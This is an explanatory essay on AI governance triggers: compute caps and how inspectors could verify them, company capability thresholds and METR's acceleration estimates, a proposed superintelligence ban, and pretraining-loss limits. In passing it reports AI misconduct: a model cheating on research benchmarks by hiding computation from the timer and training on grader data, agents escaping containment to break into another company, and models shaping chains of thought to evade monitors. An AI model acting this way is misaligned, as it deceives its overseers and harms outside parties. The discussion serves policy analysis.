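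The small number of experts matters less as AI systems take over research, because anyone who has such a system can copy it, and a copy is harder to find than a person. Scher expects this shift within several years and thinks AI may do most or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A cap adopted late would depend on a research ban that inspectors could hardly enforce.

### Why the limit falls on training, and why rivals must be able to check it

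In August 2026 another MIRI researcher argued in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) that a government that wants to restrain AI should act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett defines a dangerous model as one that could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build another that could.

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. A government that prevents training therefore has to watch a limited number of large sites. If it waits until the model exists, it has to watch every small group of chips that could run a copy.

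Deleting the model does not solve the problem. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government may know it has destroyed every copy but have no way to prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Rivals need proof of each other's compliance because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model able to automate AI research. Each would have to accept the other's definition of that ability and the other's tests, and would probably want access to the other's most valuable models. A training limit of 10^24 operations would leave less to dispute. Compliance would also be easier to check, because training depends on chips, which are physical objects that a few companies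 make and that use a lot of electricity.

Scher and colleagues compare compute thresholds to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty used test yield as a proxy for the development of larger warheads, which it was meant to hinder. Numerical limits like this prevent disputes about the meaning of words, and they can work even with an imperfect measure if both sides can check it.

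### How inspectors could count the compute

Inspectors can't simply read the amount of training compute from a finished model, so they have to know where the chips are and how they have been used. Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities and enter it in a register. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register could exceed the cap only very slowly.

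New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies are involved in making them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre.

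Finding the chips already sold is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but around a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can help detect large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least about 10,000 chips are detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

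What a hidden site could do depends on where the cap is. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would take:

- a little over one day to reach 10^24 operations
- about 12 days to reach 10^25
- about four months to reach 10^26
- a little over three years to reach 10^27

A secret site just small enough to escape detection could exceed MIRI's cap in a day or two, but would need years to exceed the 10^27 caps. The lower cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but enforcing it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

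Once inspectors find the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling compute and rated how close each was to being used. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and some mechanisms fall into more than one class depending on the version.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
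|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls, legal duties to report compute |
| Near term | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of training, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed cryptographically |

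Billing records show how many chip-hours a customer has bought from one provider, but not what the customer did elsewhere. A developer could split a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations into 58 pieces of 10^22 and spread them over several providers. Power meters can show that a large computer is busy, but without other evidence they can't show whether it is training a model or running a climate simulation.

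To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a request that only that chip can respond to. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The more ambitious tools would measure training directly. The H100 has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. A treaty would need counters that the owner cannot alter. In a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the parameters at intervals, and an inspector would rerun part of the training to check whether it led from one copy to the next. A built-in off-switch would stop the chip unless the chip regularly received a new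 licence.

Ansari reports estimates that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. The tools most needed for a treaty between rivals are therefore among the least mature. Existing rules don't make full use of even the simpler ones. Ansari points out that the European Act and Biden's former order relied on figures from the companies themselves, with no independent technical check. Outside verification of compute, one of Heim and Koessler's six properties, is so far mostly a possibility.

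Under MIRI's plan, monitoring would begin with existing chips, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic inside the declared facilities. If these could not show what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off. This works today, but it also stops any useful services the chips were running.

A national limit on a few known developers is easier to enforce because their data centres are large, their cloud providers keep records, and inspectors can visit. Ansari thinks existing tools are sufficient for the reporting and licensing that domestic rules require. Hidden foreign sites become decisive only if a country will limit training only on the condition that its rivals do too.

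### What changes when a filter becomes a cap

A filter that catches a harmless model does limited damage, because the developer can test the model and show the results to the regulator. Under a cap there is no model to test, so if a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would have produced something harmless and useful, nobody finds out, and the regulator gets no evidence that the threshold is too low. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting its technical body raise the thresholds and exempt work that it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. But the body would have to make both decisions without having seen what larger models can do.

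Both a filter and a cap can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. The European Commission can designate such a model after the fact. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could ask for copies of any model trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations and could order a pause if they found something alarming. The technical body's director could also immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days. These powers make MIRI's cap less rigid than a fixed number would be, but they depend on testing, and a test during training may come too late to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

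A developer whose run was wrongly forbidden can carry it out later, once the cap has risen, while a dangerous model may be impossible to recall. This gives defenders of a cap a good answer to the charge that its mistakes can't be corrected. It also explains why Scher and colleagues combine the strictest possible requirement with a very low threshold, although Heim and Koessler advise that stricter requirements should normally go with higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. For someone who puts the risk far lower, decades without stronger models are a serious loss, and Scher and colleagues themselves list lost benefits and some risk of authoritarian abuse among the drawbacks.

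The evidence that compute tracks capability also supports using compute as a filter more than as a cap. A filter has to pick out the strongest models of its time, and the study of 809 models suggests that compute does this well. But keeping models below a fixed level of danger for years, as a cap must, works only if the same number of operations keeps producing roughly the same capability. Heim and Koessler don't claim that it will, and they expect regulators to update their thresholds.

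A cap also gives developers more reason to improve efficiency. A company has little to gain from staying below a threshold that triggers only reports and tests, but if crossing it is banned, every improvement in efficiency lets the company build a stronger model legally. Heim and Koessler could treat such progress as separate from evasion, but under a cap it becomes the obvious way around the limit. Restrictions on research are therefore nearly essential to a lasting cap, as Barnett accepts for any restraint longer than a few months.

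Governments also cannot use compute to decide when to impose a cap. Barnett wants them to follow the capabilities of current models, especially their ability to automate AI research, to know when restraint has become necessary. Barnett advises them to prepare early by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, because there may be no clear warning before it is too late. In this plan, evidence about capability triggers the cap, and compute determines which training runs it forbids.

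## The case for triggering on measured capability

A simpler rule than Barnett's would use capability to decide both when to restrain AI and which training runs to forbid. A model does harm through what it can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A rule based on capability would allow a very large but harmless model, and it would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

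The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues for capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says a threshold would ideally be a level of risk, such as a yearly probability of mass deaths. Aviation regulators can set limits like this because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but AI has no such record. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and more closely linked to harm than compute is. The Forum admits that a capability threshold alone can miss how people will use a model. Its members also have an interest in the matter, since they run most of the capability tests themselves.

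Capability triggers also give developers less reason to look for ways around them. Training more efficiently can keep a company under a compute cap, but not under a capability threshold. A company can stay below a threshold for biological weapons by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, but doing so makes the model safer, which is the purpose of the rule.

The argument is especially strong for a limit on training successors. Much of the worry about them is that an existing model will do most of the work of building the next one, so that capabilities grow faster than safety work. The developer can measure the existing model's ability to do AI research before the successor's training begins. It would need to forecast the successor's capabilities only if the rule depended on them.

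### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary framework with thresholds for AI that does AI research. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, the threshold is reached when AI can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers in important fields. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research, and it will consider the threshold crossed if its models meet either a replacement test or an acceleration test.

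Models meet the replacement test if they could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. They meet the acceleration test if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect.

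Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its training compute, and better algorithms triple what it gets from each operation. Its effective compute, the product of the two, grows ninefold. To double the rate of progress, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling every researcher's output might produce much less growth than that.

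In July Anthropic narrowed the acceleration test by also requiring that the trend look likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only kept progress at its old pace while other sources of improvement ran out, no matter how much slower research would have been without AI.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop training. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recalls that in its original policy Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The company dropped this in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development in two situations:

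- It has a model over the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are no more than a few months apart, so neither situation is likely to arise often. Anthropic may still pause in other cases, as it did in November, but it has not promised to.

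The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is at the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

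OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development even if it plans no release, and it must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. On paper, this is the closest any of the three companies comes to a training limit. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, objects that the framework never defines the standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing its own standard. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

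Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. In the September 2025 version, one level for AI research applies once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another once AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind says it looks for these abilities with early-warning tests and then assesses the model more broadly. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to notice risks sooner. Crossing a critical level brings stronger security and limits on use, including large-scale use inside the company, but does not automatically halt training. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the framework still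 relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The three companies would respond to very different amounts of acceleration. Progress at three times the old rate would exceed Anthropic's factor of two, fall short of OpenAI's factor of five, and perhaps count as "substantial" at Google. Legislators would have to choose one definition.

### From test scores to a verdict

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how a company applies such a threshold. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic began with a set of automated tasks from AI research. *Section 2*, an online extract of the card, lists the results beside those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6:

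| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program for AI chips (best result) | 190 times | 399 times |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model (average) | 34 times | 52 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (highest score) | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language (tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% |

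Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the set. In some trials it cheated, either by moving computation to where the timer did not count it or, in the forecasting task, by finding the grader's data and training on it. Anthropic excluded these trials from the scores.

The model had passed all the tests, but this did not show whether it could replace human researchers. Each task has a clear goal and an automatic score, whereas a researcher also has to choose what to work on and notice when a result is wrong. Failing the tests could have shown that the model fell short of human researchers. Under a simple rule, passing them all might have counted as crossing the threshold.

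Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 of its staff, and only one thought the model could already do the job. The card also gives examples of where the model fell short of human researchers. Anthropic gave most weight to its daily use of Mythos Preview, in which the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

For the acceleration test, Anthropic compared the model's gains with the earlier trend. The gains were above the trend, but the company attributed the difference to causes other than AI-assisted research. Staff had made several claims of large gains from AI in the first weeks of use, but these had not held up.

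Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said, "We hold this with less confidence than for any prior model." It also acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was difficult to show to outsiders.

Anthropic (2026) had described the same difficulty in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold, which then included fully automating entry-level research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the company's risk report from that month and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the tests, so Anthropic's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in an updated version of the review.

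Eighteen people who use a model every day may judge it better than any benchmark can, but they work for the company that wants to continue training, and other employees might have answered differently. If a law used such a survey to decide whether to stop a training run, the result would depend on whom the company asked. The current policy also has no separate threshold for entry-level research, although Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. An entry-level threshold would be easier to test and give more warning.

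### When the measured acceleration is close to two

By the summer, the acceleration test mattered more than the replacement test. In September, Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers, but AI's effect on the pace of progress was closer to the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the *Risk Report*.

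METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because models that are not yet dangerous will sometimes cross a threshold set early enough to give warning. A rule that halted training at that point would often stop harmless work.

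A longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. AECI, Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

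Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from these figures that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under its policy, it need only be plausible that automation substantially caused the doubling, and METR's guess of 80 percent easily meets that condition. Whether progress has doubled is less certain, because the confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it.

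The dispute continued with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. METR tested an early version and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. This is evidence on the replacement test but doesn't settle the acceleration test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's reassurance about automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

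A legal trigger could settle some of this in advance by naming the index, the baseline period and the body that does the calculation. Lawmakers would also have to decide who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, because METR's figures neither prove a doubling nor rule one out. On those figures, a run could go ahead if the regulator had to prove a doubling to stop it, but not if the developer had to rule one out before starting.

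OpenAI faced a similar choice over hacking skills. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand of its agents escaped containment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert thought Critical might require a more severe attack, such as taking control of the core of an operating system.

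OpenAI took on the burden of showing that a newer model lacked Critical capabilities, and announced that it could not rule them out. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, and customers can use both models. A Critical rating has therefore not stopped OpenAI from releasing a stronger model.

### How much research AI leads

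Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks. On one that tests whether models can reproduce published research, success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

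The simplest internal measure is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that research has sped up by much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the whole job goes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Researchers may also use the extra code to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

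In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can rate far more work than people could review, and applying the same method every month can show a trend. The percentages themselves are less certain than the trend, because they depend on what counts as leading a piece of work and on whether the models give too much credit to models like themselves.

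*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

The 46 percent success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. The rate can rise without the model improving if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents. If they start handing over harder tasks, it can stay the same even though the model has improved. OpenAI also decides what counts as a completed task and how long a person would have needed to do it.

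The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI's research is more automated than Anthropic's. Neither directly measures how fast capabilities are improving. If the 26 percent of work led by Claude had once taken 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still supervise and check its work. To use either measure as a trigger, a regulator would have to know how it relates to the acceleration the rule is meant to prevent.

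### What embedded evaluators can check

All of these figures come from the developers, but outsiders can now check some of them. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report, was still subject to earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely, though it made no redactions.

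For its study of acceleration, METR used such access to hold about 15 interviews over eleven weeks and examine internal benchmark scores, computing budgets, headcount and surveys. Its staff could compare the private risk report with the public one, which let them tell readers that "not yet by a factor of 2" left out something important. They could also check whether growth in compute explained the faster progress, which nobody could have done from published figures.

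METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

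OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to the earlier critique of OpenAI's framework, outside groups helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but nobody outside the company assessed self-improvement. The new agreements will fill this gap only if an assessor's scope includes self-improvement.

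None of these organizations can stop a training run. If one finds that a company has misjudged its own threshold, the company can disagree and carry on. The critique proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. A capability trigger in law would probably need this, since a developer should not have the final say on whether its own training must stop. The evaluators would then need access before the successor's training run begins, and enough independence to keep operating if they lost a company's goodwill.

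### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching capability trigger so far proposed in Congress is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, after the incident at Hugging Face and other security failures. Under the bill, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligent AI. In a summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions of such a system, either of which is enough:

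- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the law would apply before a superintelligence existed. It would prohibit the ability to subvert shutdown commands, for example, according to Common Dreams. With a capability trigger, a developer may learn that a model is superintelligent only after training it. A ban on precursors addresses this weakness by giving inspectors earlier, more limited abilities to look for in today's models.

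Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. At first, the pause would be the bill's main limit on successor models. It would apply regardless of any model's capabilities, and it would end when the regulator was ready, not when a developer had shown that its next model was safe.

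In November, the magazine Reason made the main objection in a headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The wording of the summary makes this a serious concern, because current models match or exceed most people on a broad range of written tasks, and the definition does not specify how many domains are enough or whether to compare a model with an average person or an expert. The phrase about easy modification widens the definition further, since a model that falls short today might qualify later with better tools. The ban on subverting shutdown has a similar problem. Read literally, it would punish an agent's ability to interfere with the program meant to stop it, even if the agent never tries, and an agent that can break into computers probably has that ability.

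Supporters of the bill want to stop advanced development because they think existing systems are already escaping control, so they would not see its effect on companies training models today as an objection. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" when their leaders admit that they do not fully understand the technology. But a law meant only to pause stronger models, and not to ban those that millions of people already use, should have a definition that excludes the models already in use.

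The bill has little chance of passing soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear and treated it mainly as a sign of growing demand for aggressive AI policy. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target AI that builds better AI and leave most present uses alone, but it would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement that a court could apply. Anthropic's acceleration test is an attempt at one, and the company revised it in April and July 2026, noting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

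## The case for triggering on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is much easier to measure than the acceleration of research, because developers already record it during training as a single number. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with three objections. Both men published loss figures for their own companies' models, although developers rarely share such figures.

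### Calculating the loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss at each point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the whole text.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gives the right ones probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 10 percent:

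loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 = 1.15

The last token makes up half of the total because the model gave it a low probability. A token predicted with certainty would add nothing. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which here gives 3.2. A model guessing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time would have the same loss. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and OpenAI's chart labels the loss "log-perplexity".

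A small change in average loss can reflect a large change in prediction on hard tokens, because many tokens are easy. Suppose a model predicts nine tokens in ten almost perfectly, so nearly all its loss comes from the tenth. If the average loss falls by 0.15, the loss on each hard token falls by 1.5, and the model assigns the correct token about 4.5 times as much probability as before.

### Different tokens and different texts

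Loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Suppose a second model splits the same line of code into six tokens, and its six probabilities multiply to 1 in 100, as the first model's four do. Its total loss is still 4.60, but its loss per token is 0.77 instead of 1.15, so it looks much better even though it predicts the line equally well. Dividing by the number of characters removes the difference: if the line has 20 characters, both models have a loss of 0.23 per character.

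Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this is easy, and that OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal. OpenAI's own series may also need adjusting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

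Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training, and admits that the sample is small. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Patel and Han (2026) met the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models on text collections from different years. They judged the models by their answers to test questions, because loss on one fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data.

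Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than Ord feared. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code, and miscellaneous material), all dating from after the models' training data ended. Results on the three mixtures agreed closely, although results on individual sources sometimes diverged. A common limit would still need one agreed text and one agreed unit. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models run from 0.313 down to 0.225, far below any of OpenAI's, but each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

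### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a program to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because the better a program predicts text, the less space it needs to store it. On this view, surprising new capabilities also emerge mainly through progress in compression, so a measure of compression should track them no matter how much of the research AI ends up doing.

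The table gives points from OpenAI's series. The last column, calculated from the loss, is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | 47% |
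| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

OpenAI's models began to produce notable mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

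Pachocki proposes shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit and its milestone. By the time anyone first uses a model in the new range, he also wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

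His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki had warned in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models reason in settings where they also talk to people and use tools, and developers have to supervise much of that communication, which gives a model an incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

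That last point is a particular reason to use loss as the trigger. As loss falls, a model can do more without writing anything a monitor could read. The trigger and the condition for ending the limit therefore concern the same danger, which makes Pachocki's proposal more complete than Anthropic's six-week delay.

Pachocki does not specify a figure for the first limit, a test for whether a new monitoring method is good enough, or who would judge either. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that is right, developers would either stay at the first limit for a long time or accept a weak milestone to move on.

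### How soon a limit would take effect

OpenAI could reach Pachocki's range early in 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

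Whether the newer rate will last depends on its cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. In this account, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its March 2026 model delivered the gains from two years of research at once. Some larger runs followed, using accumulated computing capacity. If so, part of the steep fall is catching up, and the curve should flatten again. gw does not claim to have proved this, only that any other explanation should have to be shown to be better.

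Anthropic's figures give this reading some support. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Between April and its unreleased November model, loss fell by another 0.025, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's curve therefore became about twice as steep, while OpenAI's became about seven times as steep. The comparison is rough because it uses only the end points and compares a released model with an unreleased one. But if AI were speeding up pretraining research equally at both companies, the two curves should have steepened by similar amounts.

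### What loss registers and training compute does not

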